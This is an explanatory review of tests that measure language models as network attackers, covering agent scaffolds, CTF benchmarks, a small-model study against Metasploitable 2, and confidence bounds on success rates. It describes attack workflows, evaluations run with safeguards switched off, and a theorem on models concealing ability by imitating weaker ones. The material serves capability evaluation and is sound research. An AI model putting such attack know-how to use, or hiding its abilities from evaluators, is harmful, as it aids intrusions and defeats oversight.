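# Lower-bound measurements of hacking ability in general-purpose language models

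## How a language model is tested as an attacker

Since 2023, researchers have been testing language models as hackers. They connect a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, to ordinary security tools, have it attack a computer they have permission to attack, and count its successful break-ins. In many of these tests, nobody has trained the model specifically for hacking. The score is usually called a lower bound because the model can do at least this much, and someone who tried harder might get it to do more.

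### Attack by permission

Offensive security is the branch of computer security that finds weaknesses by attacking. Its standard exercise is the penetration test, in which a system's owner authorises testers to break in, much as a criminal would, and report how they did it. A weakness they can use is a vulnerability, and the technique or program that takes advantage of it is an exploit. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into five phases: reconnaissance, scanning, vulnerability assessment, exploitation, and the work that follows a successful break-in, including the report. Privilege escalation means turning an ordinary user's access into an administrator's ("root" access on a Linux machine), and lateral movement means using one compromised machine to reach the next.

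### The model and the software around it

A language model starts out as a neural network that predicts how a passage of text continues. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. Given a question, the network may continue with more questions, so developers train it further to follow requests. In this stage, called instruction tuning, they show it many requests paired with good responses, and usually then reward the responses that people prefer. The resulting model is general-purpose, and it has learned a good deal about security because the public web contains a lot of material on the subject.

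Task-specific fine-tuning would be another round of training, on data or rewards from offensive security. An evaluator who uses a model off the shelf skips that round and leaves the weights as the developer released them. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) say an evaluation should state whether the model was fine-tuned for the task, along with the model's settings, tools and available computation.

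On its own the model only produces text. To attack anything it needs a scaffold: the software that gives it tools, memory, prompts and a loop of action and observation. (Model and scaffold together make up what the field calls an agent.) Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write the loop as three operations, repeated at each step *t*:

rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ)

sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

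On each turn, the model receives its memory *m*, a text that begins with the task description. It writes a response *r* containing an action *a*, normally a command for a Linux machine. The scaffold runs the command, which may change the state *s* of the environment and returns an output *o*. The scaffold then adds the response and the output to the memory. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches its maximum number of turns.

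Only the first of the three lines involves the model. The model's weights do not change during the attempt, so it can keep what it learns about the target only in *m*, and the designer of the scaffold decides what *m* keeps. The agent that Zhang and colleagues built kept the opening prompt and the last three turns, so a clue from turn two was gone by turn six unless the model had repeated it. The model also never sees *s* directly. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the set-up as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formalism for a series of decisions made with incomplete information.

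The commands run inside containers, sealed-off software environments that behave like separate computers. Containers protect everything outside them and make runs comparable. The harness of the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), for instance, resets its containers between runs so that each attempt starts from the same state.

Some scaffolds also contain a controller, a part that makes decisions by fixed rules, which may rank targets or block certain commands. The framework in *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) is a mild case. It offers the model a decompiler (a tool that turns a finished program back into readable code) for some categories of task but not for others, such as web tasks, where it would be a distraction. The people who wrote this rule therefore partly decide which tools the model uses.

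Finally, the token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text. Each one takes computation to process, so the budget also limits the compute an attempt may use. Models have also had their own length limits, which can end an attempt too. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, about a quarter of GPT-3.5's failures came from exceeding its length limit, compared with under 5 per cent of GPT-4's.

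### What counts as success

The easiest test to run has the model answer questions about hacking but not do any. WMDP, a multiple-choice set that 3CB cites as an example, has 1,987 questions written by experts as proxies for dangerous knowledge. A program compares each choice with an answer key. A good score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not whether it could carry out a twenty-step attack if the third step failed.

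Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) test a model's hacking ability by asking it to recover a secret string, the flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. Human competitors have played CTFs since 1993, in categories such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. For a model, the evaluator packages each task as a description, some starting files and a program that checks the submitted string against the flag. The score is 1 for the right string and 0 for anything else. In one of their tasks, Zhang and colleagues put a dummy flag in the files given to the agent and the real flag only on the server, so that the agent has to attack the server to solve the task.

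A checker's result is reliable only if the task itself works. Zhang and colleagues attached a solution script to every task to prove that it can be solved. Older collections had no such guarantee. InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from the high-school practice platform picoCTF, contains some broken ones. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) leaves out ten as erroneous, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) also leaves out some as unsolvable. Two scores on "InterCode-CTF" may therefore be based on different numbers of tasks.

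All-or-nothing scoring doesn't show how far a failed attempt got, so Zhang and colleagues also broke their tasks into sub-tasks, each a question with its own answer. In one run, GPT-4o answered four of five, missing the question about which file contained the flaw, but still produced the flag at the end, so it scored 4/5 on sub-tasks and 1 on the final question. The unguided score is measured separately, without intermediate questions, and comes closest to the result an attacker working without hints would get.

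Attacking a single vulnerable machine is a less clearly defined task. Platforms such as HackTheBox and VulnHub publish practice computers that run several services, some harmless and some planted as bait, and the attacker must work out where to start. Success normally means gaining administrator control, which is easy to confirm from inside the machine. To award partial credit, Deng and colleagues compared each model's attempt with a standard solution. Three certified testers had first attacked every machine independently and written up their routes.

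Cyber ranges go further by simulating a network of several machines, on which someone can attempt an entire multi-step attack, from gaining a first foothold to reaching a final objective such as a protected database. An attempt succeeds if it reaches the objective, but because few attempts may do so, evaluators often also count the stages completed.

Other tests use real software. The evaluator takes vulnerabilities from public databases, where each has a CVE ("common vulnerabilities and exposures") number, and rebuilds the affected program in a container. Real programs do not come with flags, so the evaluator has to add one or write a check that the exploit had its intended effect. The results also depend a good deal on what the model gets to read beforehand. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which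 GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of 15 recently disclosed vulnerabilities when it had the public description and 7 per cent when it did not. The first figure mostly measures exploitation, while the second also includes finding the vulnerability.

This ordering, from quiz to real software, is rough. The first human team to solve the hardest task in Cybench took nearly 25 hours, longer than it takes to break into many practice machines.

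All the interactive tests report a solve rate, the share of tasks or attempts that end in verified success. When a model gets several tries at each task, the rate per task can be much higher than the rate per attempt. Shao and colleagues gave each model five tries at a task and counted the task as solved if any one of them worked. If a model has a one-in-five chance on each try and the tries are independent, its solve rate is 20 per cent per attempt and 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, under the five-try rule.

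### From one script to a research field

This line of work began with a small experiment in *Getting pwn'd by AI* (Happe and Cito, 2023), which explored whether a model could be a sparring partner for penetration testers, who are in short supply. Happe and Cito wrote a script that connected GPT-3.5 to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine on which it already had an ordinary user's access. The script repeatedly prompted the model for the next command towards root access, ran it and returned the output. They reported that the model gained root access "routinely" but gave no solve rate. Single runs were erratic because the model tended to fixate on one aspect of the machine, and results became stable only over tens of runs. They also saw little sign of planning over several steps. For example, the model would request a search that found promising files and then not use them.

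Deng and colleagues supplied the counting that same year. Their benchmark had 13 practice machines, divided into 182 sub-tasks, and they tried three chatbots on it. A human expert typed in whatever the model proposed and reported back what happened, under instructions to add nothing, even when the model was plainly wrong. (There were exceptions. The experts used their own knowledge to operate graphical tools, and they corrected commands that had merely gone out of date.)

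| Model | Machines fully compromised (of 13) | Sub-tasks completed (of 182) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 95 |
| Bard | 2 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 42 |

GPT-4 completed more than half of the individual steps but compromised well under half of the machines, and none of the hard ones. The most common cause of failure was lost context, meaning that the model no longer had access to earlier findings when they became useful. PentestGPT, the system that gives the paper its name, is a scaffold that keeps a running tree of tasks to address this problem.

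Later benchmarks did not need a person to type the model's commands. Yang and colleagues introduced InterCode-CTF in 2023. A year later, Shao and colleagues assembled 200 tasks from a university-run competition and tested five models, none of which solved more than one task in eight in any category. Claude 3 beat the median human team in the competition's 2022 final, with 1,500 points to 1,321, but scored nothing in either round of 2023. The survey by He and colleagues reports that Claude 3 ranked above the 50th percentile of human participants, which is true of the 2022 final but too generous as a general statement.

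With Cybench, Zhang and colleagues moved to professional competitions and measured how hard each of their 40 tasks was for humans by how long the first team took to solve it. Those times ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without sub-task guidance, the best models of 2024 solved nothing that had taken the first team longer than 11 minutes. This result applies only to those models in that scaffold and is now out of date.

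He and colleagues had collected 81 papers by June 2026, 2 of them from 2023 and 29 from the first half of 2026. Fifty-five present attack systems, 19 present benchmarks, and the rest are surveys or work on defence. The survey sorts the designs into four phases. In the first, models could only advise a human at the keyboard. The second used single agents with their own tools, and the third used teams of agents that divide up the attack. In the fourth, since 2025, some groups have trained models by reinforcement learning, with captured flags as the reward, instead of using them off the shelf. CTF platforms are therefore now used for training as well as testing.

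The survey also reports that the average of the best success rates in the benchmark papers fell from 30 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in 2024 and below 15 per cent in 2025 and 2026. The average fell even though models did not get worse at hacking, because benchmark designers moved from competition puzzles to real vulnerabilities and multi-machine networks. In addition, the 2023 figure comes from a single benchmark, and each score dates from its benchmark's publication, so the averages exclude later models.

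Researchers have continued to test off-the-shelf models alongside the training work, including some quite small ones. One study tested an 8-billion-parameter model against a practice machine. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) reuses the InterCode tasks to test models small enough to run on local hardware, and gives them two functions, one to run a command and one to submit a flag. The setup is similar to Happe and Cito's, apart from the automatic checker.

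A correct flag or a root account is fairly solid evidence that the attack worked, but a score of zero can have many causes. Shao and colleagues recorded attempts in which the model gave up, ran out of turns or never connected to the target, and 3CB counts refusals as ordinary failures. A solve rate combines all these outcomes into one percentage, for a model that nobody prepared for the work.

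## One small model against a practice machine

In *Tiny Enough to Break In*, You, Adavelly and colleagues (2026) report a solve rate of 10.9 per cent for a small model running on ordinary hardware, which they call a lower bound. The experiment is simple enough to follow from beginning to end. They also make other claims about what the number bounds, some of them in the opposite direction.

A remote access trojan is malware that lets an attacker control someone else's computer from a distance. It carries out commands, but a person still has to choose them. The six researchers, all at the University of Virginia, wanted to know whether a small language model could make those choices while running on the infected computer, with no connection to an outside service. They tested only the model's cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and they ran it on the attacker's side without building the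 malware. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about how well such malware would hide or survive on a victim's machine.

### Three containers and a controller

The laboratory consists of three containers on an isolated network. One runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, and serves as the attacker's computer. Another runs the target, Metasploitable 2, which has deliberate weaknesses in its operating system and network services. Rapid7, the security company behind the machine, offers it for training and target practice in *Introducing Metasploitable 2!* (2012), which links to a guide on how to break into it. The third container runs the controller, a Python program that connects everything.

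The model is dolphin3-cyber-8b, which has 8 billion weights. A close relative, Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, is a general-purpose, instruction-tuned model for local use, and its makers let the owner decide what it should refuse. Refusals therefore probably hindered this agent less than they would hinder one built on a commercial chatbot. The word "cyber" in the name suggests extra training on security material, which doesn't fit well with the description of the model as off the shelf.

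At the start of a run, the controller uses Nmap, a standard network scanner, to find the services running on the target. It records each service's port, protocol, name and version, along with a note on its relevance. It then ranks the services by rules the researchers wrote by hand. A bind shell, which gives a command line to anyone who connects to it, gets the top rank, 100.

For each service, the model and the controller then go through a loop. The model receives the records, the current objective and the earlier actions and results, then proposes a command with a short reason. The controller checks that the command stays within the permitted scope, has the right address and suits the service. It also blocks certain common mistakes, such as options that a tool doesn't support. If the command passes, the Kali machine runs it. The controller searches the output for signs of access, classifies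 any failure (for example, as a syntax error or a timeout) and returns the result to the model with the number of attempts left. If the model keeps trying the same family of commands, the controller instructs it to switch tools, revise its strategy or declare that no valid action remains.

The loop ends when access is verified or the number of attempts reaches a cap. You et al. don't state the cap, which anyone repeating the experiment would need to know.

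This controller does more than most, filtering the model's actions before they run and adding its own interpretation to the outputs before the model sees them. The researchers could watch through a dashboard and pause between steps, but could not change the model's actions. They kept no automatic count of human interventions, so their statement that no operator took part relies on their description of the sessions.

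### Six successes in 55 tasks

Each open service or ranked point of attack counts as one task. A task succeeds only if the output proves that the agent can run commands on the target, for instance by showing a root prompt. Finding information about a service, even useful information, does not count as success. After a round of changes to the parser and the controller, the team ran the checklist three times.

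| Run | Tasks | Solved | Success rate | Score (of 100) | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 2 | 9.52% | 11.67 | 260 s |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 11.76% | 13.24 | 253 s |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 11.76% | 13.24 | 241 s |
| All | 55 | 6 | 10.91% | 12.72 (mean) | 251 s (mean) |

The reported rates imply that the agent succeeded at 2 of 21 tasks in one run and 2 of 17 in each of the other two, which adds up to 6 of 55. In every run it got into the same two services, the bind shell and an FTP (file transfer) server, and no others. The total runtime averages about 14 seconds per task.

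The score combines three quantities:

S = 0.6C + 0.2E + 0.2R

*C* is the percentage of tasks that reached verified access. *E*, for efficiency, rises when the agent solves tasks in fewer attempts. *R*, for reliability, falls when the agent runs into dead ends or proposes commands that the controller has to block. If *C* is the success rate in the table, it contributed 5.7 points to the first run and 7.1 to each of the others. On that assumption, the agent earned only about 6 of the 40 points available for efficiency and reliability, and the first run scored lower mainly because its list was longer, even though the agent broke into the same two services.

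You and colleagues attach little importance to this score. Its weights reflect their own judgement that access matters most, and nobody outside the study has validated them. They consider the score meaningful only for comparing runs within the study, and say an established benchmark such as Cybench would be better for comparing systems. They report the task counts so that readers can ignore the score.

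The solve rate depends just as much on what counts as a task. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same six authors, tests two much stronger models on Metasploitable 2. In that study, one verified access counts as solving the whole machine, and both Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in every trial. By that rule, the 8-billion-parameter model also solved the machine in all three of its runs, a success rate of 100 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when each service counts as a separate task.

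The difference between models is clearer when their results are compared service by service. In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o attack seven services on the same machine, ten times each, and it succeeded in 59 of the 70 runs. The small model had failed on six of those seven services. However, the scaffolds differed, and success in the GPT-4o experiment meant retrieving a particular file. A model listed as Llama3-7B, also tested in the *APT-Agent* project, never succeeded in an attack.

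### The pattern of failure

In both of its successes, the small model gained access in a single step that the scan results made obvious. The other services, including remote login, file sharing, databases and web servers, required the model to work out what to do next. It often recognised that a service mattered but picked a tool meant for a different one, got the syntax wrong, or started a program that waited for keyboard input the agent couldn't give. It also sometimes mistook a failure for progress.

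You and colleagues consider poor recovery from errors the most serious weakness. The controller reliably noticed repetition and told the model to change course, but the model frequently sent back what amounted to the same command in different words. The controller could stop an endless loop, but it couldn't make the model think of something else. (They see an opening for defenders here, because monitoring software could pick up the same repetition.)

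The one-step explanation fits the results, but it is based on two services, both of which the controller had ranked high, at 100 and 80. The number of steps a service takes also depends on the tools. For services that depend on guessing a password, Li and colleagues had supplied a short list of passwords that included the right one. GPT-4o needed an average of 1.2 rounds in the exploitation stage for Telnet, a remote-login service, the same as for the FTP server, but the small model never got into Telnet.

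Larger models can get stuck in much the same way. Lovelace and colleagues reviewed three runs in which Kimi K2.5 stalled on two harder practice machines, and in all three it kept varying a tactic that had already failed. Happe and Cito noticed a similar fixation in GPT-3.5 in 2023.

Some small models do much better at work that involves trying, failing and revising. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested twelve configurations of off-the-shelf Qwen models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. Each agent received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and had to construct an input that would crash the program. The agents submitted 3,501 inputs over 360 runs, nearly ten per run, and could use the results of earlier submissions to improve later ones. The smallest model, half the size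 of the one at Virginia, succeeded in 14 of its 30 runs. When agents failed, they had usually identified the right flaw but couldn't construct a working input.

The success rates aren't comparable, because crashing a program is a different task from breaking into a computer over a network, and because each of those runs could last two hours. Still, the result weakens the case that small size alone explains the failures on Metasploitable 2. You et al. tested only one model family and acknowledge that they can't separate its limits from those of small models in general.

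### Bounds in both directions

The Virginia team derives bounds on several different quantities from the same six successes. They introduce the term "lower bound" when comparing their work with earlier projects. They connected an instruction-tuned model to real tools instead of a simulator, and did not fine-tune it for attacks. Since further training might improve the result, they describe it as "a lower bound, not a best case". The bound applies to the model and this controller together, which can get into at least two services on this machine.

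Because the scoring rule is strict, the paper also treats its results as a lower bound on the agent's usefulness to a human operator, who could use a half-finished investigation that earned no credit in the test. That is plausible, although much of the information came from Nmap and the controller, which an operator could use without a language model.

The team never ran the controller with a simple rule in place of the model, matching a tool to each service in order of rank. If such a program would have solved *b* of the tasks, the model added 6 − *b* successes. That cannot be more than 6, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the model's contribution. You and colleagues think the controller could plausibly have got into both services by itself, in which case *b* is 6 and the model added nothing. The figure would still be a lower bound for the model and controller together, but it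 would no longer be evidence of the model's own ability. The team plans to run this experiment before any other. They also warn that the model may have remembered the solutions from the many walkthroughs online.

The easy target also favours a lower failure rate. Metasploitable 2 is built to be broken into, and a well-secured computer would demand more reasoning. The authors therefore call their failure rate of 89 per cent (49 of 55) optimistic, meaning that they would expect the agent to fail more often elsewhere. They tested no second target, so this is a judgement and not a measured bound, though it seems a safe one.

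### Feasibility and operational capability

You et al. find that a local model can complete the cycle of observing, deciding and acting without a person or a cloud service. They distinguish this architectural feasibility from operational capability, and conclude that the resulting agent is not yet an effective attacker.

A few verified break-ins are enough to show that the agent can complete the cycle. The team writes that the two services the agent did get into show that "the plumbing works, not that the reasoning does". Showing operational capability would require reliable success on varied targets, over sessions much longer than four minutes, and with someone trying to stop or mislead the agent. The team tested none of these conditions.

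They nevertheless consider the feasibility result more important for security. They argue that the surrounding software already works, that the reasoning is improving fastest, and that even a poor attacker can be dangerous if attempts cost almost nothing. They acknowledge that they expect future small models to reason better but haven't measured this.

The feasibility result is also narrower than the malware scenario that prompted it. The agent never ran on a victim's computer. The team recorded under 50 megabytes of memory use, but that covers the controller's container and leaves out the model. García-Carrasco and colleagues list 18 gigabytes for the weights alone of a 9-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision. Storing the weights at 4 bits each would cut that to about a quarter, still several gigabytes. You and colleagues expect the model's resource use to be far more conspicuous on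 a victim's machine than their own figures suggest.

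## Why a success sets a floor and a failure sets no ceiling

You et al. called their 10.9 per cent a lower bound because further training of the same model might have raised it. The same reasoning applies to nearly every test of this kind, and we can state it exactly with some notation.

### The two bounds

Let s(m, e, t) be the chance that model *m* succeeds at task *t* under elicitation method *e*. The method is everything the evaluator does to bring out the ability, including prompts, tools, compute and any further training. Now take a set *E* of methods, for example all those open to a particular attacker. The model's capability at the task, relative to *E*, is its success rate under the best method in the set:

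C(m, E, t) = the highest s(m, e, t) over all e in E

No member of a set can exceed the set's maximum, so for any one method e₀ in *E*:

s(m, e₀, t) ≤ C(m, E, t)

The left-hand side of the inequality is the floor, and the difference between the two sides is the elicitation gap. The inequality also holds for a benchmark of many tasks, because an evaluator who uses one scaffold throughout cannot do better on average than one who uses the best method for each task.

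One method is enough to establish a floor, but a ceiling is a number *u* such that s(m, e, t) ≤ *u* for every method in *E*, including those nobody has tried.

Adding methods to *E* can raise the capability but never lower it, so publishing a better scaffold can invalidate a ceiling but not a floor. A ceiling for a large set of methods also holds for any subset of it, which matters for later claims about attackers.

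An evaluator who applies the inequality to real attackers needs four premises. The success must be genuine, a problem covered in its own section. The method must be available to the attacker in question. The claim must allow for sampling error, since the evaluator estimates *s* from a handful of attempts. The claim must also be limited to the tasks tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) illustrates this last premise with a model that answers 60 per cent of a standard set of security questions correctly. The model will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but its score may not carry over to real attacks, which are not drawn from it.

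### A test without safeguards

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network. AISI wrote that the findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But the models ran with their safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which makes it harder to judge whether the same ability is available to users.

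The method *e* includes running the model without safeguards. OpenAI's staff can use that method, and so can testers with the same access. Someone who stole the model might come close. An ordinary subscriber can't use it, because the public versions have safeguards. OpenAI also planned to restrict the most advanced cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models, to a group of testers at first. The result therefore sets a floor on what someone with AISI's access can do with the underlying model, but not on what a subscriber can do with the public version.

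AISI's result isn't a ceiling for the subscriber either. AISI acknowledged that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve on it, and a subscriber might have any of these. If the subscriber copies AISI's method exactly, and safeguards stop a fraction *b* of attempts and leave the rest unaffected, the subscriber's success rate is (1 − *b*) × *s*, where *s* is the success rate without safeguards. If *s* is at least 78 per cent and the safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100, the floor falls to 0.78 per cent. Someone would have to measure *b* separately, and it would vary with the user's skill and persistence.

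Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes an earlier set of tests in which AISI switched off the filters against cyber misuse to measure the underlying capability instead of the model's behaviour behind the filters. AISI has a good reason to test this way, because that capability remains if the safeguards fail. A break-in through the public product would set a floor that applies to more people, because an evaluator with special access could do the same thing. Members of the public may not be able to repeat a break-in that relied on special access.

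### How much a few attempts can establish

Long attacks are expensive to run, so evaluators often report ten or a dozen attempts. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. In the December test, GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two OpenAI models, succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

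Neither 30 per cent nor 100 per cent is a safe floor, because a model can be lucky. The usual remedy is a one-sided 95 per cent lower limit, the success rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5 per cent of the time. If *p* is the true rate and the attempts are independent, the chance of 12 successes in 12 is p¹². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

For 3 of 10, the calculation adds up the chances of 3, 4 and so on up to 10 successes:

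Σ (from k = 3 to 10) C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.09

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. Similarly, the upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of getting no more successes than were observed is 5%. After 0 successes in 10 attempts, the evaluator solves (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 and gets about 0.26.

| Result | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
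| 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| 12 of 12 | 78% | 100% |

Each limit is one-sided at 95 per cent and applies to one model, one method and one task. The upper limits are not ceilings in the sense defined above. After ten failures, an evaluator can say that this scaffold with this budget probably succeeds less than 26 per cent of the time, but the calculation does not cover other scaffolds or budgets.

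The ranges are wide, and results from repeated tests vary within them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives that model 2 of 10 on the corporate network, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives it 3 of 10. Mythos Preview went from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 between the same two rounds of testing. Either change could be due to chance alone or to an updated version of the model.

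A single success is better evidence that a model can do something than of how often it will succeed. The US standards agency NIST reported that Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, completed the same attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. That conclusion follows if the success was genuine, but the result supports a floor of only half a per cent on the success rate.

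The number of attempts has to include every run started. GPT-6 Astra solved the December network in every *completed* run, but that wording leaves open how many runs did not finish and why. Leaving out runs stopped by a power cut does no harm, but those that exhausted their budget were failures, and leaving them out raises the floor artificially. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt, but doesn't give the number of attempts. That number matters because three straight failures leave an upper limit of 63 per cent on the success rate, while thirty leave one of less than 10 per cent.

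Trying many methods and reporting only the best result can set the floor too high. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 scaffolds, ten attempts each, and every scaffold has a true success rate of 10 per cent. The chance that at least one scores 4 or more out of 10 is about 23 per cent. The 95 per cent lower confidence limit for 4 out of 10 is 15 per cent, so the evaluator would report a floor above the true rate of every scaffold. The risk of this error is about 23 per cent, rather than the nominal 5 per cent. Running the best-scoring scaffold again and counting only the new attempts removes the problem.

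### Why 55 tasks are not 55 trials

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and share one success rate. For the 6 successes in 55 tasks on Metasploitable 2, it gives a lower limit of about 5 per cent. But those tasks came from three runs over much the same list of services, and the successes were on the same two services every time. If each run's two successes had been randomly distributed among 17 services, there would have been 136 possible pairs, and the chance of both later runs matching the first would have been 1 in 136², or about 1 in 18,500.

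The services therefore have very different success rates, and the evaluator learns little about services in general by running the list again. If each service counts as one observation, there are 2 successes in 17, and the lower limit on the success rate is about 2 per cent. Even that limit assumes that the 17 services are a random sample from a larger population, but they were not chosen at random.

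It makes more sense to treat each service separately. The agent got into the bind shell in 3 of 3 runs, so the lower limit on its success rate there is 37 per cent. For a service it never got into, the upper limit is 63 per cent, so three runs can't rule out that the agent would succeed half the time. If the software always picks the model's most probable next word, repeated runs may be near copies of each other and provide even less evidence. AISI has published HiBayES, a statistical framework for evaluation data with this layered structure, where attempts belong to tasks and tasks belong to families.

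The December result has the same weakness in a more extreme form. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve wins were all on the same network, so they give twelve observations of its luck there but only one of how it does on hardened networks in general. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

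### Two arguments against ceilings

Repeated attempts with one method can show how often it fails, but not whether another method would succeed. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that after a failure, more training, a different scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might still produce a success, and that nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have elicited a model's best performance. They cite a model whose score on one set of memory flaws rose from 5 to 100 per cent with a new scaffold and repeated tries. They add that a model with parts of a skill may pick up the missing parts during a task from the text in its context, so weak scores on each component don't rule out success on the whole task.

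They consider this an inherent limit of measuring ability by observed behaviour, which more thorough testing can't remove. They are right that a failure can't prove the model lacks the ability, but it can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the test was to bring out the ability if the model had it. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can break into a certain system. If the method would reveal that ability 90 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 9 per cent. If it would reveal it only 20 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 44 per cent. A failure can therefore be strong evidence, but only for an evaluator who knows the method's detection rate, which is usually unknown.

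*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes every agent, human or machine, by which inputs it can tell apart. Suppose an evaluator can only sort four programs into two pairs, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. A model that can tell all four apart can answer as if it saw only the pairs, and the evaluator can't detect the additional ability. A second model that can't tell program 2 from program 3 must give both the same answer. Because the evaluator expects different answers, it will see at least one mistake.

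Mahran proves this asymmetry in general. Passing a test shows that a model can draw at least certain distinctions, but failing it shows that a distinction is missing only if the model is cooperative, meaning that it passes whenever it is able to. No behavioural test can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one, however discerning the evaluator. Treating failure as a sign of concealment also gives wrong answers. Under exhaustive testing, that rule flags every model that is really weaker than the evaluator and misses a concealing model that passes as the evaluator's equal.

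The theorem is too narrow to establish a claim about hacking. It concerns telling inputs apart, which is necessary for a task but not sufficient. A captured flag shows more, because the agent carried out the attack. Mahran also assumes that a model keeps no memory between questions, whereas a hacking agent accumulates memory as it works. And he proves that a perfect imitation exists, but not that any model could find or compute it. The theorem is still useful because it makes explicit that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model *lacks* an ability is assuming that the model cooperated.

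Some ceilings come from knowing how a system is built. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) give the example of GPT-2, an early text model that cannot process audio because of its architecture and training data. They warn that such arguments get harder to make as systems become more autonomous and able to acquire tools on their own.

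### How an able model can fail

The most common reason a model fails a task it could do is weak elicitation. The scaffold may lack a tool, discard an important clue or stop the attempt too soon. AISI found that raising the usual compute cap changes both how capable models appear and how fast the most advanced ones seem to improve.

A model that gets stuck early in a long attack also leaves its ability at the later stages untested. In AISI's spring 2026 tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. It stalled in the office network that came first and never reached the industrial machinery, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Its failure therefore gave no information about whether it could attack the machinery. By May, Help Net Security was reporting 3 successes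 in 10 attempts at the same simulation. Developers often update models without renaming them, so the later successes may have come from different weights.

Two evaluators can also reach different results with what is nominally one model. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the capabilities it had observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December, the same model successfully attacked AISI's hardened network. These results don't contradict each other, because the targets differed and "hardened" is not a standard measure. Irregular rightly limited its conclusion to what it had observed. Anyone who had read that conclusion as a general limit on the model would have had to withdraw that reading after AISI's result.

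Refusal produces low scores of another kind. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, gave eight models 20 web-security challenges in two settings, five times each. In one setting, six of the eight were highly proficient. In the other, with the same deliberately flawed pages, three of those six refused every time. Jones and colleagues combine the results into a utility score:

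U = P × (1 − R)

*P* is the share of challenges solved in the first setting, and *R* is the share refused in the second. GPT-5.2 refused everything and scored 0 per cent. Nemotron Super 120B refused only 3 per cent but scored 2 per cent because it worked poorly as an agent, for example producing malformed tool calls. Someone who saw only these two scores would think the models were equally weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13 per cent and scored 74 per cent.

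Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on which methods of eliciting the model's ability are considered. It counts as one when measuring what the product can do for a user who can't get past the refusal. For the underlying model, a refusal widens the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the ability a test shows and the ability the model has. Readers can judge both the product and the model better if the evaluator reports refusals separately instead of giving only a single solve rate.

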